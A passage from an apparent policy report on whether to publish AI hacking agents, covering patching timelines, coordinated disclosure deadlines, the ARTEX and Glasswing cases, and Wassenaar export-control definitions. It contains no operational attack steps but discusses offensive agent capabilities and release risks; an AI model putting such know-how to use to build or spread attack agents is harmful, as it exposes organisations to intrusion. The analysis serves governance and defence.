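Suppose an organisation takes the median 43 days to patch and attackers need 30 days to prepare an attack, so the organisation is exposed for 13 days. A new agent then cuts the attackers' preparation to two days and helps the software's maker deliver a patch four days sooner. The organisation now finishes patching in 39 days and is exposed for 37, nearly three times as long. Apart from the 43 days, these figures are invented. Defenders avoid this exposure if they have a head start and repair the flaw before attackers know about it.

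Small organisations are least able to benefit. Chin and colleagues note that the kind of system DARPA sponsored can cost more than $1,000 an hour to run if nobody limits its spending on AI models. Open tools can still be cheaper than the alternatives. A researcher at Trail of Bits, the runner-up in DARPA's challenge, told Cybersecurity Dive that companies might spend $50,000 to $75,000 on a hosted model without realising it, though Trail of Bits makes a competing open tool. But whatever the tool costs, a council with one IT worker still has to find time for repairs.

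### Which kind of openness helps

The evidence that openness helps defenders is strongest for environments. Other researchers used CAGE to find errors and expose weak defenders, and did not need an agent that could break into real networks. The most realistic environments may need more care, but builders can treat them separately. Dstl's programme, for example, includes a closed-source emulator.

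Open-weight models have a different advantage. Defenders can run them privately, and no company can cut off access during an emergency. The Hugging Face case is good evidence of this, but it is only one case.

The benefit of publishing ready-to-run agents is much less certain. Vetted users can already find flaws in shared software on everyone's behalf, so the added benefit would come mainly from unvetted organisations testing their own networks. The results of DARPA's challenge are little evidence of that benefit, because they mostly concern flaws in shared software.

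### Evidence that would settle which side gains more

A trial with small organisations could measure this added benefit. Researchers would recruit hospitals, councils and small firms, and assign them at random to four groups:

1. Their usual security tools.
2. The same, plus a hosted agent under vetted access.
3. The same, plus an open agent that they install themselves.
4. The same open agent, plus paid help with repairs.

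After 90 days, independent testers would check whether any serious flaws remained. Comparing the third group with the second would show what defenders lose when only vetted access is available. If the fourth group did much better than the third, repairs would be the bottleneck, and money for maintainers and IT staff might protect more people than publishing another agent. It would take about 160 organisations per group, or 640 in all, to detect a rise from 30% to 45% in the share without serious flaws.

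The benefit also depends on how many organisations would use the agent outside a trial. Publishing it does more good than harm if

D × b > A

where D is the number of defenders who would use the open agent but could not get vetted access, b is the yearly damage each of them avoids, and A is the extra damage that attackers do with the agent. If 10,000 such defenders each avoid $2,000 of damage, the benefit is $20 million a year. If only 500 of them ever get the agent working, it is $1 million. The trial would give an estimate of b, and surveys of actual users could estimate D. Estimating A would require the trial of attackers' uplift and the monthly intrusion figures that investigators have not published.

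A cheaper experiment could answer the question that CSET and the Turing Institute asked in 2023. Researchers would train one set of defenders against varied scripted attacks and another against a strong attacker that learns, then test both in an emulator against attackers that neither had met. If the scripts worked nearly as well, builders could keep their strongest attackers private without weakening defence much. If not, defenders would need access to strong attackers, and researchers could repeat the experiment with attackers confined to a simulator to see whether those were enough.

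## Whether vulnerability disclosure norms fit trained agents

Security researchers had to decide when to publish dangerous knowledge long before anyone built an offensive agent. Announcing a flaw in a program warns its users but also informs criminals. Many researchers therefore tell the program's maker first, a practice called coordinated vulnerability disclosure. Whether this practice suits agents depends on why it works for software flaws.

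### From private report to publication

A disclosure starts with a private report that lets the maker reproduce the flaw. The maker checks the report, judges how serious the flaw is, and writes and tests a patch. Then the finder or the maker publishes a description, and users install the patch. CERT/CC's *The CERT® Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* also includes monitoring after publication.

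CERT/CC, a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, helps when a maker does not respond to a vulnerability report. According to CERT/CC's *An Overview of the Coordination Process*, the centre checks the report, decides whether to take the case and tries to contact the maker. It starts planning publication 45 days after its first contact attempt.

CERT/CC (2000) announced the 45-day limit on a security mailing list in October 2000. After 45 days, the centre publishes the flaw whether or not a patch exists, so a maker cannot keep it secret by ignoring it. Its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* allows it to publish sooner if attackers are already using the flaw, and later if the repair requires changing a technical standard or the core of an operating system.

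Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in Google's and other companies' software, has given makers longer. From 2021 it allowed 90 days for a fix and another 30 for users to install it. On 13 November 2026 it dropped the extra 30 days. If a maker released a patch on day 80, Project Zero used to keep the flaw's details private until day 110. Now it publishes them on day 90, which gives users ten days to update.

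Silvanovich explains in *Policy and Disclosure* (2026) that AI has made long waits before disclosure less useful. Several people are now more likely to find the same flaw, and attackers can work out what a patch fixes almost as soon as it is released. Project Zero also finds several flaws a week in products where it used to find a few a year, so it no longer has time to negotiate over each one. In *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026), Anthropic gives similar reasons for shortening its own deadlines.

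| | CERT/CC | Project Zero | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline in December 2026 | 45 days | 90 days | 90 days |
| Announced changes | – | 60 days from February 2027, 30 from January 2028 | From January 2027, 30 days for serious flaws and 45 for others |
| Wait between patch and full details | No set period | No set period | 45 days, falling to 30 in January 2027 |
| Flaws already under attack | Usually sooner | A separate Google policy applies | 7 days |

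If somebody else has a chance q of finding a flaw in any given month, the flaw stays private for t months with probability

(1 − q)ᵗ

If someone else has a 2% chance of finding a flaw each month, the flaw has a 94% chance of staying private for three months. If the monthly chance is 20%, the flaw has only a 51% chance of staying private for three months, but still an 80% chance for one. These rates are invented, but they show why a 90-day wait that once made sense may now be too long.

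Anthropic will still withhold full details for a month after a patch, a kind of wait that Silvanovich considers no longer meaningful. Anthropic also allows more time for less serious flaws, whereas Silvanovich argues that a flaw's severity does not affect how likely attackers are to find it.

Makers may not be able to keep up with either schedule. Several told Project Zero that an immediate cut would expose users to unfixed flaws. They also warned that companies might fix the flaws Project Zero reported before worse ones, or stop trying to meet the deadline. Data in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) support the worry about unfixed flaws. They cover flaws that the Zero Day Initiative, another coordinator, reported to makers in the months before April 2026. A group of large American firms had fixed 28% of theirs within 90 days, and other makers had fixed 35%. At that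 pace, a 30-day rule would make most flaws public before they were fixed.

### The case for full disclosure

Supporters of full disclosure would publish flaws immediately. When CERT/CC introduced its 45-day rule, the security trainer Alan Paller objected that "the bad guys don't need 45 days", as Government Technology reported. A network administrator who knows about a flaw can switch off the affected service or watch it closely, even without a patch.

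CERT/CC replies that a 45-day deadline is already hard for a large organisation to meet, and that announcing a flaw nobody is exploiting may not serve public safety. But it doesn't favour silence either, because in its experience researchers who see no responsible way to publish often feel they have to go public to force the maker to act. Coordinated disclosure is therefore partly a way to keep researchers from choosing full disclosure.

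Full disclosure usually includes working code, which lets other defenders test their own systems. *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild* (2025) applies this standard to research on attacking language technology and counts 36% of the papers in its sample as effectively closed-source. It warns that criminals may exploit a weakness while defenders are still rebuilding the attack from a published paper. Under this standard, researchers who describe an offensive agent would normally have to release it.

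### What happens after publication

Most studies of publication are older than capable hacking agents. In 2012, Bilge and Dumitras used records from 11 million computers to identify 18 flaws that attackers had exploited before anyone disclosed them. These attacks lasted 312 days on average before disclosure. Afterward, the volume of attacks rose by up to 100,000 times, according to *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (2026). This result can support either publication or restriction, because secrecy left some victims exposed for ten months but also kept the attacks rare. Disclosure may not explain the whole rise, since defenders are more likely to notice a secret attack when it is already spreading.

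Other older studies had similar results. Mosk cites Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006), who found that attacks become more frequent in the short run after a disclosure and after a patch. Mitra and Ransbotham (2015) found that attacks come earlier in a flaw's life. Publication may still do more good than harm overall, because everyone who installs the patch is protected from then on.

Publishing a working exploit goes further than publishing a flaw, and is much less common. Householder and colleagues found public exploit code for 3,164 of 75,807 catalogued flaws, or about 4%. The code took a median of two days to appear, but some took much longer, which raised the average to 91 days. Attackers often do not wait for publication. Charrier and Weiner studied 138 exploited flaws that makers disclosed in 2023, and classed 97 of them as zero-days, which attackers use before a fix is available. *Exploited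 Before It Was Fixed?* gives both sets of figures.

Mosk provides newer evidence from Project Glasswing, Anthropic's early-access programme for Claude Mythos Preview. The study compares 13 American participants with 267 Chinese firms that could not get the model, from October 2025 to September 2026. Relative to the Chinese firms, the participants more than doubled the number of flaws they published. A second comparison, with 26 large firms outside China, found no change in the number of flaws that attackers exploited within three months, which stayed at about 6.5 a month for the participants combined. But the number of flaws with public exploit code rose by about two thirds.

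This is encouraging for supporters of publication, but exploitation is so rare that the data rule out only a large increase, such as a doubling. Mosk suggests that attackers have limited capacity and choose the flaws that pay best. Offensive agents increase that capacity, so the same large number of published flaws could lead to more attacks once many criminals have good agents.

These studies provide more evidence about attacks than about whether deadlines speed up repairs. Mosk found that makers did not take longer to fix flaws while disclosures doubled, but Mosk did not test the effect of a deadline. CERT/CC and Project Zero justify their deadlines mainly by their own experience with makers.

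### Why Shevlane and Dafoe distrusted the analogy

AI researchers began borrowing ideas from vulnerability disclosure well before they had capable hacking agents. In 2019, OpenAI called its staged release of GPT-2 "an experiment in responsible disclosure". Two students who had built and published their own version of the model criticised the delay of several months, pointing out that software flaws often stay private for only about a month.

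Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, argued that researchers were applying ideas about vulnerability disclosure too readily to AI. They wrote that whether publication helps attackers or defenders more depends on the field. Attackers gain little if they would have made the discovery anyway or cannot use it. Defenders gain a lot if publication prompts people to work on a defence, an effective defence is possible, and it can easily reach everybody at risk.

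Software flaws score well on these measures. Makers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and many programs install it automatically. Attackers also have a reasonable chance of finding the flaw themselves. Shevlane and Dafoe contrast software flaws with a method, published by a researcher in 2003, for working out a building's master key from an ordinary key. The only complete remedy was to stop using master keys, which meant changing the locks building by building.

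Shevlane and Dafoe expected much AI misuse to be more like the locks, because it exploits social habits. Criminals had already used a synthetic voice to impersonate a chief executive by phone, and no patch can stop people from trusting a familiar voice. They therefore tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. They did not count the wider benefits of open science, which could still outweigh the harm.

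Their main argument fits hacking agents only partly. Agents attack computer systems, and somebody can patch the flaws in those. But an agent can also exploit weaknesses in how an organisation has set up its own network, and each organisation has to fix those itself, much as each landlord had to change the locks.

Another part of Shevlane and Dafoe's framework, the "Goldilocks zone", fits agents better. People in this zone gain the most from a publication because they are skilled enough to use it but could not have produced it themselves. A paper describing a new attack helps a fairly narrow group because turning it into a tool takes skill. A ready-to-run agent helps many more people because it does much of the skilled work for them.

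Shevlane and Dafoe also reject the defence that another team would soon have published the same thing. They suggest that researchers instead ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. For offensive agents, this approach avoids the problem of many releases that each seem harmless compared with the last one.

### Owners, repairs and end dates

Coordinated disclosure needs somebody who can act on the warning. A flaw in a browser can be reported to the browser's maker, but a general agent may threaten thousands of organisations that its builder has never heard of. A laboratory that trains an agent to attack one company's product can still warn that company. If a framework works only with hosted models, the companies that run them could study it before release and learn to block its requests. Such early access would have achieved little with ARTEX, because most attackers used permissive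 models.

It is also hard to say when the danger from an agent has been repaired. Its builder could report every flaw it finds and release it once the makers have fixed them all. Suppose it finds 300 flaws in widely used programs and the maintainers fix 50 a month. They would finish in six months. But if a better model comes out after four months and the agent uses it to find another 250, the number left to fix is

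300 − (4 × 50) + 250 = 350

which is more than at the start. If this keeps happening, the builder can never release the agent. The numbers are invented, but the wait ends only if repairs outpace new discoveries.

Delaying publication also reduces risk less for an agent than for a flaw. Agents improve with newer models, so an agent released after a year's delay could be more dangerous than the one its builder tested. The delay can still reduce the risk that publication adds if defences improve in the meantime or attackers get equivalent tools elsewhere.

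The biggest difference is in how much pressure a deadline puts on software makers. A maker that knows its flaw will become public in 90 days has a strong reason to fix it. If a laboratory announces that it will publish a general agent in 90 days, the maintainer of a small program does not know whether the agent will find a flaw in it, and so has much less reason to act. An automatic deadline would therefore release the agent without putting the same pressure on anyone.

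So the recent cuts to disclosure deadlines are not a reason to release agents sooner. Project Zero and Anthropic want software makers to fix known flaws before attackers find them, and makers can do that without the agent that found the flaws. American export rules similarly make allowances for reporting a flaw to whoever has to fix it, but these would rarely cover sharing an agent.

### What carries over

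Of the vulnerability disclosure norms, advance notice applies best to trained agents. Before publishing a flaw, CERT/CC may tell anyone it trusts who can help solve the problem, including outside experts, makers whose products are unaffected, and operators of critical infrastructure at risk. An agent's builder could similarly give response teams a few weeks before release to run it on a closed network and learn to recognise its traffic. Google published the first major warning about ARTEX 96 days after the tool's release. With advance notice, defenders might have had detection rules ready on the day of release, although attackers can change open code to avoid such rules.

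Builders could also give the public some notice without revealing how the agent works. Willis (2025) announced a trial in which Project Zero, within about a week of reporting a flaw, names the maker and product and gives the report date and deadline, but no technical details. One entry in Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* lists a macOS flaw reported to Apple on 30 October 2026, with a deadline of 28 January 2027. A laboratory could similarly announce that it has an agent that attacks, for example, office networks, and say when it plans to decide whether to release it. However, the announcement might encourage others to build similar agents.

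Builders can also have software makers repair the flaws an agent finds before the agent is released. Glasswing is the best test of this so far. Before getting the model, each participating firm published an average of about 4 flaws a month that its own staff had found. Afterwards, the average was 32. Mosk found no sign that the extra work slowed repairs of flaws reported by outsiders, and the data rule out a slowdown of more than about 13%.

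However, the 13 firms together published only about 470 more flaws a month than before. At that rate, publishing the 10,000 serious flaws that Glasswing's partners had found by June would take about 21 months. This is only a rough estimate because the two figures cover different groups of organisations. Mosk concludes that fixing flaws may become the bottleneck.

Maintainers therefore need some control over the pace of reports. Anthropic says it agrees on a sustainable pace with maintainers before sending them many reports, and includes a patch where it can. *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (Zorz, 2026) describes OpenAI's five-stage plan for AI-found flaws, which lets maintainers decide who learns of a flaw first. The American government has its own coordination programme, Gold Eagle. Experts interviewed for *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*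 (Geller, 2026) said the government had oversold the programme, but that it could help organisations decide what to patch first.

A builder can also tie a delay to an event, as Anthropic does when it waits a set time after a patch before publishing full details. An agent may never stop finding flaws, so its builder needs to choose an event that can happen, such as makers fixing all the flaws that one version had found by a particular date. In the earlier example, the maintainers would clear the original 300 flaws in six months if they dealt with those first, even if a newer model found more in the meantime.

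### The cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. No single company can patch the weaknesses because they are in the underlying mathematics. The remedy is to move to newer standards, designed to resist attacks by quantum computers, which use different mathematics and do not have the same weaknesses. The companies said the findings were not an immediate threat to the public.

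The companies had promptly told the US government about the weaknesses and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. In their statement, they told the public that the weaknesses exist and how to avoid them, but withheld the names of the algorithms, their own methods and the exact dates of discovery. They plan to move their own systems to the new standards in the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now.

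Anthropic had openly published other cryptographic attacks that did not threaten systems in use. In July, its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described attacks on HAWK, a new digital signature scheme, and on a reduced version of the widely used cipher AES. The different treatment is consistent with the reasoning behind coordinated disclosure, because people depended on the systems affected in December and needed time to replace them.

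Because so much is withheld, outsiders cannot check the findings, and organisations cannot tell which of their systems to replace first. The secrecy is also unlikely to last. If two companies separately found such weaknesses, others could too, and Anthropic and OpenAI point out that laboratories outside the United States are also doing research.

The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser discussed the findings a day before the statement, after American agencies had mentioned them publicly. Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, supports careful disclosure when a discovery could threaten systems in use, but opposes slowing the research. Goldwasser argues that cryptography became strong through decades of open scrutiny, and that nobody can assume discoveries will stay within one country or a few laboratories. Goldwasser co-founded a company that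 sells encryption products, and so has a commercial interest in the subject.

Goldwasser's argument supports letting researchers keep looking for weaknesses, but it does not require anyone to publish the models that find them. Anthropic and OpenAI cite Goldwasser to defend their testing, and have tightened security around their most capable models. This is a precedent for disclosing what an AI system has found while keeping the system private.

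The statement gives no date or event after which the companies will publish their methods. They could wait until most important systems have moved to the new standards, but if the weaknesses affect encryption, publication could still expose old messages that somebody intercepted and stored.

### What a norm for agents would have to specify

A disclosure norm for offensive agents would need to answer at least six questions:

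1. **Which releases does it cover?** It should cover ready-to-run agents, and trained policies that come with software to carry out their actions. Abstract simulators could stay outside it.
2. **How does the builder test the agent?** The test should use the strongest model that the public can run with it, and the builder should repeat it if a better one appears before release.
3. **Who gets advance notice?** Response teams in several countries need it, as do companies that host models and operators of critical infrastructure.
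4. **What ends the wait?** One answer is the repair of a fixed list of flaws, with a date for reviewing the decision if repairs stall.
5. **Who decides if the builder and the response teams disagree?**
6. **What justifies an earlier release?** One reason would be good evidence that attackers already have an equivalent agent.

The review date is the hardest part. If the builder must publish on that date, people whose software is still unrepaired will suffer for their suppliers' delays, but waiting for every repair would let one slow company block the release indefinitely. Project Zero avoids this by publishing on time whether or not the flaw has been repaired, but it reveals one flaw at a time, whereas an agent could expose every remaining flaw it can find. An independent reviewer could instead remove an abandoned program from the list or allow a partial release.

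Several researchers have proposed parts of such a norm. Zhuo and colleagues want release tiers, and Happe, Cito and Wachter recommend controlled access for attacking components. Shevlane and Dafoe suggest comparing different forms of release, from basic ideas to easy-to-use tools, and putting extra effort into defensive tools to publish alongside the research. Anthropic's disclosure deadlines and OpenAI's five-stage plan specify in more detail who learns what and when, but they cover the flaws that AI finds, not the release of agents.

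## The Wassenaar dispute over defining intrusion software

A licensing law must define which agents it covers more precisely than a voluntary norm, because an exporter who misjudges an unclear case breaks the law, while builders following a norm can settle such cases among themselves. Members of the Wassenaar Arrangement tried to define hacking tools for export licensing in 2013, when they agreed on the term "intrusion software". The United States took more than eight years to bring its own version into force.

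### Surveillance sales and the 2013 amendment

The controls began as a response to spyware. After the Arab uprisings of 2011, the archives of fallen governments showed that North American and European companies had sold surveillance technology to security agencies in the region. Carnegie Endowment's *Internet Freedom and Export Controls* (2016), testimony to a US human rights commission, names Libya and Bahrain among the buyers. Existing export rules did not cover some of the products. Critics blamed France and Britain for allowing sales to authoritarian governments, and each country proposed an addition to the Wassenaar list.

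The 41 states that were then members adopted two new controls in December 2013. One covered systems that search the traffic of a whole national network, and caused relatively little argument. The other covered products for breaking into computers. It defined intrusion software as programs that get past security measures and either take or change data or divert another program, a definition American rules still use. The control applied to products that generate, operate, deliver or communicate with such software, and to the technology for developing it, but not to the software itself.

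Wassenaar decisions have no legal force in a member country until that country writes them into its own law. Japan and the EU countries did so within about two years. The United States usually takes around six months, but this time it took 17 months just to publish a draft.

### The American draft and the renegotiation

BIS, the export control bureau, published its draft in the Federal Register on 20 May 2015 as *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation*. The product entries included penetration testing tools that use intrusion software to find weaknesses, and the technology entry included "proprietary research on the vulnerabilities and exploitation" of computers. Exporters would have needed a licence for every country except Canada, with almost no exceptions. BIS would normally have refused a licence for anything with zero-day exploits or rootkits, which hide an intruder's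 presence. It could also have demanded parts of the source code.

BIS received almost 300 comments and later sorted the complaints into three groups. Many commenters thought the entries covered far more than the drafters intended, many expected a heavy licensing burden on legitimate work, and many feared that the control on technology could cripple security research. Critics included Google, Cisco and Symantec. BIS's parent, the Commerce Department, withdrew the draft, and 125 members of Congress signed a letter of concern to the President's national security adviser.

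Van Diepen of the State Department told two House subcommittees in *Statement of Vann H. Van Diepen* (2016) that the draft had "missed the mark", but he defended the controls, saying that most other members had applied them for over a year "without apparent controversy". His colleague Ann Ganzer was less sure about the Wassenaar text. "If I had the information I had today, clearly we would have negotiated differently," she said, according to Nextgov's *Wassenaar Arrangement could get a redo over cyber* (2016).

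In March 2016 the Commerce Secretary announced that the United States had proposed removing the control on technology for developing intrusion software. Wassenaar's members decide by consensus, and most had already put the 2013 text into their own laws. Hinck (2018), in *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools*, reports that the American negotiators failed to get narrower wording in December 2016. They tried again the next year, and in December 2017 the members agreed to three changes:

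1. The product entries now refer to "command and control" of intrusion software, where they used to refer to operating it or communicating with it.
2. The technology entries no longer cover information that people exchange for vulnerability disclosure or incident response.
3. The software entry no longer covers programs that only deliver updates the system's owner has authorised.

Katie Moussouris, a security professional who advised the American delegation, praised these as fixes for the industry's complaints. The definition of intrusion software stayed the same.

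BIS published an interim rule in October 2021, with a new exception that lets most exports go ahead without a licence. The rule took effect on 7 March 2022, and BIS issued the final text on 26 May. BIS received only 12 comments this time. That suggests the changes had met most of the objections, although some critics may have lost interest after six years.

### Ordinary techniques inside the definition

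The most detailed technical criticism, *Why Wassenaar Arrangement’s Definitions of Intrusion Software and Controlled Items Put Security* (Bratus, Capelis and colleagues, 2014), came before the American draft. It argued that the definition describes methods programmers use every day. Microsoft's Detours library, for example, intercepts a program's calls to Windows and sends them to other code. Developers use it to repair and monitor programs, and malware authors use it to insert malicious code. BlackICE, an early personal firewall, installed itself by changing how Windows ran.

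To meet the definition, software must divert a program and also evade monitoring or defeat a protection. Bratus and colleagues argue that useful software does this too. Modern systems load parts of a program at random places in memory so that attackers cannot find them. Software that repairs a running server has to search the memory for those parts, so it literally defeats the protection. An official would probably not treat such a repair tool as spyware, but its maker has to rely on the official's judgment.

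Their stronger objection was to the control on surrounding products. Listing the tools that make exploits, but not the exploits themselves, assumes that the tools are more suspicious. But security research advances mainly by automating what people used to do by hand. A fuzzer, for instance, feeds a program malformed inputs until something breaks. Early fuzzers reported more crashes than anyone could investigate, so researchers built tools that also write an exploit to prove that a particular flaw is dangerous. Writing exploits makes these tools more useful to defenders, but it also makes them products that generate intrusion software.

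The definition may also be too narrow. Ruohonen and Kimppa (2019), in *Updating the Wassenaar Debate Once Again*, point out that many attacks exploit errors in a program's own logic without running any outside instructions. They also warn that the controls could conflict with other rules, such as the payment card industry's, which call for penetration testing. A company might have to run a test but need a licence to send the tool to its foreign office.

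Bratus and colleagues proposed instead controlling "exfiltration software", meaning software that sends out data it did not create without informed permission from the data's creator or from the computer's user or administrator. This would cover spyware, which has to send out such data, but not Detours. The proposal suits the original aim of protecting dissidents, but it would miss some offensive agents, since an agent can encrypt a hospital's files for ransom without sending any of them out. Whether an agent was covered would also depend on permission, even though a penetration tester and a thief could use the same agent to copy the same file.

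### Reporting flaws to foreign companies

Companies were more worried about everyday cooperation. According to Hughes Hubbard's *Uncertain Fate of Cybersecurity Export Rule Following Congressional Inquiry*, commenters feared that companies would need licences to work with foreign staff on their security teams and to run "bug bounty" programmes, which pay outsiders anywhere in the world to report flaws.

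At the January 2016 hearing, Iain Mulholland of the software company VMware said that over half of the outside reports of flaws VMware received in 2015 came from people or organisations in Wassenaar countries, and that most of these would have required a licence, according to HSToday. A researcher might not know which country a report was going to, because VMware had engineers of several nationalities in several time zones. Mulholland expected small research firms to stop reporting flaws if they had to apply for licences.

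The figure also casts some doubt on that prediction, because most Wassenaar members already had the control in 2015 and their researchers were still sending reports to VMware. The researchers may have ignored the rule or never heard of it, or their governments may have read it more narrowly than Mulholland did.

Under the 2017 exemption, BIS requires no licence for reporting a flaw privately to a foreign maker, which largely resolves this objection. But researchers also share findings unrelated to repairing a particular flaw. In 2021, commenters asked BIS to exempt the routine sharing of exploits for security purposes, or to count it as fundamental research. According to the Federal Register, BIS refused to amend the rule and replied that much of what they described, such as information on attackers' tactics, had never been controlled.

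### What the drafters meant to catch

Just Security's *Changes to Export Control Arrangement Apply to Computer Exploits and More* warned soon after the 2013 meeting that the new controls could cover zero-day exploits. In a follow-up, Just Security reported that people involved in the negotiations said critics had misread the text. The negotiators said they wanted to curb trade in large commercial surveillance systems such as FinFisher, whose maker marketed it to secret police, and did not mean to control the exploits and rootkits that researchers use. They hoped surveillance products could be distinguished by the large staff and supporting software needed to run them.

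Privacy International drew the same distinction, but the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, sided with the security industry against the 2015 draft. Even some organisations that had asked for controls wanted narrower ones.

The follow-up accepted the negotiators' account of their intentions but objected to the wording. It asked whether a security auditor's rootkit really differs from the tool that installs it, and when a line of code becomes "specially designed" to install intrusion software rather than any other program. This concern soon proved justified when BIS, in the American draft, read the wording as covering penetration testing products, even though the negotiators had been thinking of FinFisher.

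Israel, which follows the Wassenaar lists without being a member, also struggled with the definition. According to Hinck, it tried to define intrusion software more rigorously in early 2016, but a few months later it substantially cut back its licence requirements.

### Chilled research and permissive licensing

VUPEN, a French firm that sold zero-day exploits to governments, was the first company to change its behaviour publicly. After the 2013 amendment, it announced that it would sell only to approved government agencies in approved countries. Supporters of the controls could count this as a success, although the negotiators said they had excluded exploits like VUPEN's from the controls. The announcement also does not show how many sales VUPEN gave up.

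Researchers also became cautious. In February 2015, security professionals reported an email alert about Pwn2Own, a contest that awards researchers prizes for breaking into popular software. The alert called exploits "export controlled items" and advised entrants to consult their lawyers, according to The Register (2015).

That September, Hewlett-Packard pulled out of the mobile phone version of the contest, planned for Tokyo in November. Its disclosure coordinator, the Zero Day Initiative, blamed the complexity of getting licences in real time. According to SC Media's *HP pulls sponsorship of hacking contest over Wassenaar Arrangement*, the company had reportedly spent more than $1 million studying the new rules. In *PacSec (Tokyo Nov 11-12)*, the organiser, Ruiu (2015), called the withdrawal the "first bona fide research casualty" of the new wording. Ruiu planned to hold the contest anyway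 and asked others to put up prize money.

This is good evidence that the controls deterred at least one large company from legitimate research, and that the trouble extended beyond the American draft. HP was worried about Japan's version of the rule, which was already in force. Four months later, Van Diepen told Congress that other countries had applied the control without apparent controversy. The 2017 changes would probably have helped HP, because BIS now lists bug bounty organisers among those who can receive information under the disclosure exemption.

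The controls did little at first to stop the kind of seller they were aimed at. The Italian company Hacking Team sold surveillance tools openly, and nobody doubted that the definition covered them. But Italy gave it a blanket licence to export worldwide, as a Symantec executive told the same hearing. A leak of the company's files in July 2015 revealed customers in more than 20 countries, including Sudan. Italy did not revoke the licence until 2016. A better definition would not have stopped Hacking Team any sooner, because the Italian authority was willing to approve the sales.

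The burden on American exporters is harder to judge. BIS's forecast of about 50 licence applications a year under the new entries on intrusion tools is not a count, and the way BIS calculated it gives little reason for confidence. BIS had no shipping records for these products, so it started with all American exports of telecommunications, computer and information services in 2019, worth about $55.7 billion. It assumed that 12.1% of them needed a licence, the average for all exports, which comes to about $6.7 billion. At $40,000 a shipment, that makes roughly 168,000 shipments. BIS then estimated that 0.03% of these would require an application:

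168,000 × 0.0003 ≈ 50

If the right percentage were 0.3%, the estimate would be about 500 applications. The other 120 applications in BIS's total of 170 rest on firmer evidence, because they match 120 shipments made in 2020, under older entries, to countries where the new exception would not apply.

### The wording applied to an agent

Suppose an American laboratory has built an unpublished agent specifically to write exploits that get past security software, send them to a target and give commands to the code they install. It could pass the agent to three foreign recipients:

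| Recipient and purpose | Does the agent generate, deliver or command intrusion software? | Is the exchange for a repair? |
|---|---|---|
| A university laboratory that wants to compare it with its own agent | Yes | No |
| A software maker that needs it to reproduce a flaw in its product | Yes | Yes |
| A secret police force that wants to read journalists' messages | Yes | No |

The "command and control" wording cannot distinguish the laboratory's use of the agent from the secret police's, because the agent does the same things for both. The older wording would also have covered the agent. However, the change may help builders of some defensive agents, because an agent that exchanges messages with captured malware to study it communicates with intrusion software but does not necessarily command it.

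The wording could also miss some attack agents. An agent that logs in with stolen passwords and copies files with the network's own administrative tools may never use anything that meets the definition of intrusion software. The same is true of some agents that exploit errors in a website's logic. Either kind of agent could do more damage than a university's agent that the entries clearly cover.

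The test of purpose separates the software maker from the secret police, but it wrongly groups the university laboratory with the police, since the laboratory has no flaw to repair. The test also helps exporters of information more than exporters of tools. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *License Exception Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE) Flowchart*, an exporter classifying an item reaches the question about disclosure only if the item is technology for developing intrusion software. For a finished agent, the first question is what its makers designed it to do.

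BIS can better distinguish these cases when it considers who receives an item. In one of its examples, an American uses controlled software to train a private company's incident responders in a country such as China. The training needs no licence if only the responders attend, but the same training may need one if a few government officials join them. BIS advises trainers to ask who the recipients are, why they want the training, what they will receive and what they will do with it. The answers would also distinguish a university from a secret police force, although a government could use a university as a front.

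Governments can therefore use a legal definition to set who has to ask for permission, but not to reliably separate attack tools from research tools. They need to add research exemptions to a broad definition and revise a narrow one more often. Governments could exempt laboratories that exchange agents for tests on isolated networks, as they already exempt people who exchange information about flaws. Officials would still need a way to check that the recipient was a real laboratory and that the agent stayed there.

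The Carnegie testimony suggested a lighter alternative for the 2013 controls. Exports to countries with systemic human rights violations would need approval, while exports elsewhere would only require the seller to notify the government of the product and customer. For agents, this would spare most laboratories the wait for approval and give officials a record of who has the tools. But it would do little to stop a buyer in a country where sellers only have to notify the government from passing an agent on.

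Any change to the shared text will also take much longer than attackers took to start using ARTEX, which they were doing within five weeks of its release. In 2018 the American government had until March to submit proposals for that December's meeting. On the same timetable, members could adopt a proposal submitted in March 2027 by the end of that year, and American rules might follow in mid-2028 if BIS took its usual six months. The 2017 changes took more than four years to reach American law.

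### What licensing records could settle

BIS and other licensing authorities could publish yearly figures for each entry on intrusion tools, covering the number of applications, approvals and refusals, the type of recipient and the time each decision took. If American exporters filed about 50 applications a year and got answers within weeks, the direct burden on research would be small. Thousands of applications, or waits of several months, would support the critics. Authorities could also publish the number of requests to classify a product, which would show how often exporters cannot tell whether the entries cover it. They should count AI agents separately, since a rapid increase could otherwise go unnoticed among the figures for older testing tools.

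Data on refusals would help to show whether the controls stop harmful sales. If an authority approves nearly every application, as Italy effectively did for Hacking Team, its licences protect nobody, although having to apply may still deter some sellers. It would also help to know who was refused, because an authority can approve most universities and refuse most secret police forces, a distinction that the definition of intrusion software cannot make.

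Licence records would not show research that people abandoned because of the rules. Comparing countries could give an estimate, because Japan and the EU countries had the controls by about 2015 and the United States did not until 2022. VMware and other software makers could count the flaws that researchers in each country reported to them from abroad. Suppose that reports from European researchers rose from 100 a year to 110 after 2015, while reports from American researchers rose from 100 to 150. The controls might then have prevented about 40 European reports a year, unless something else, such as more generous bug bounties in the United States, explains the difference. If European reports also fell behind those from countries outside Wassenaar, the controls would be a more likely cause. If European reports recovered after the 2017 exemption, that would suggest that careful wording can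 undo some of the harm.

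## Whether export control can reach published code and hosted models

Negotiators wrote the Wassenaar controls for products that a seller hands over to a buyer. The maker of an offensive agent can keep it on a server and let foreigners use it remotely, or post the code for anyone to copy. In June 2026 the American government tried to require licenses for the use of two hosted AI models, and over the summer officials considered measures against openly published ones.

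### Eighteen days in June

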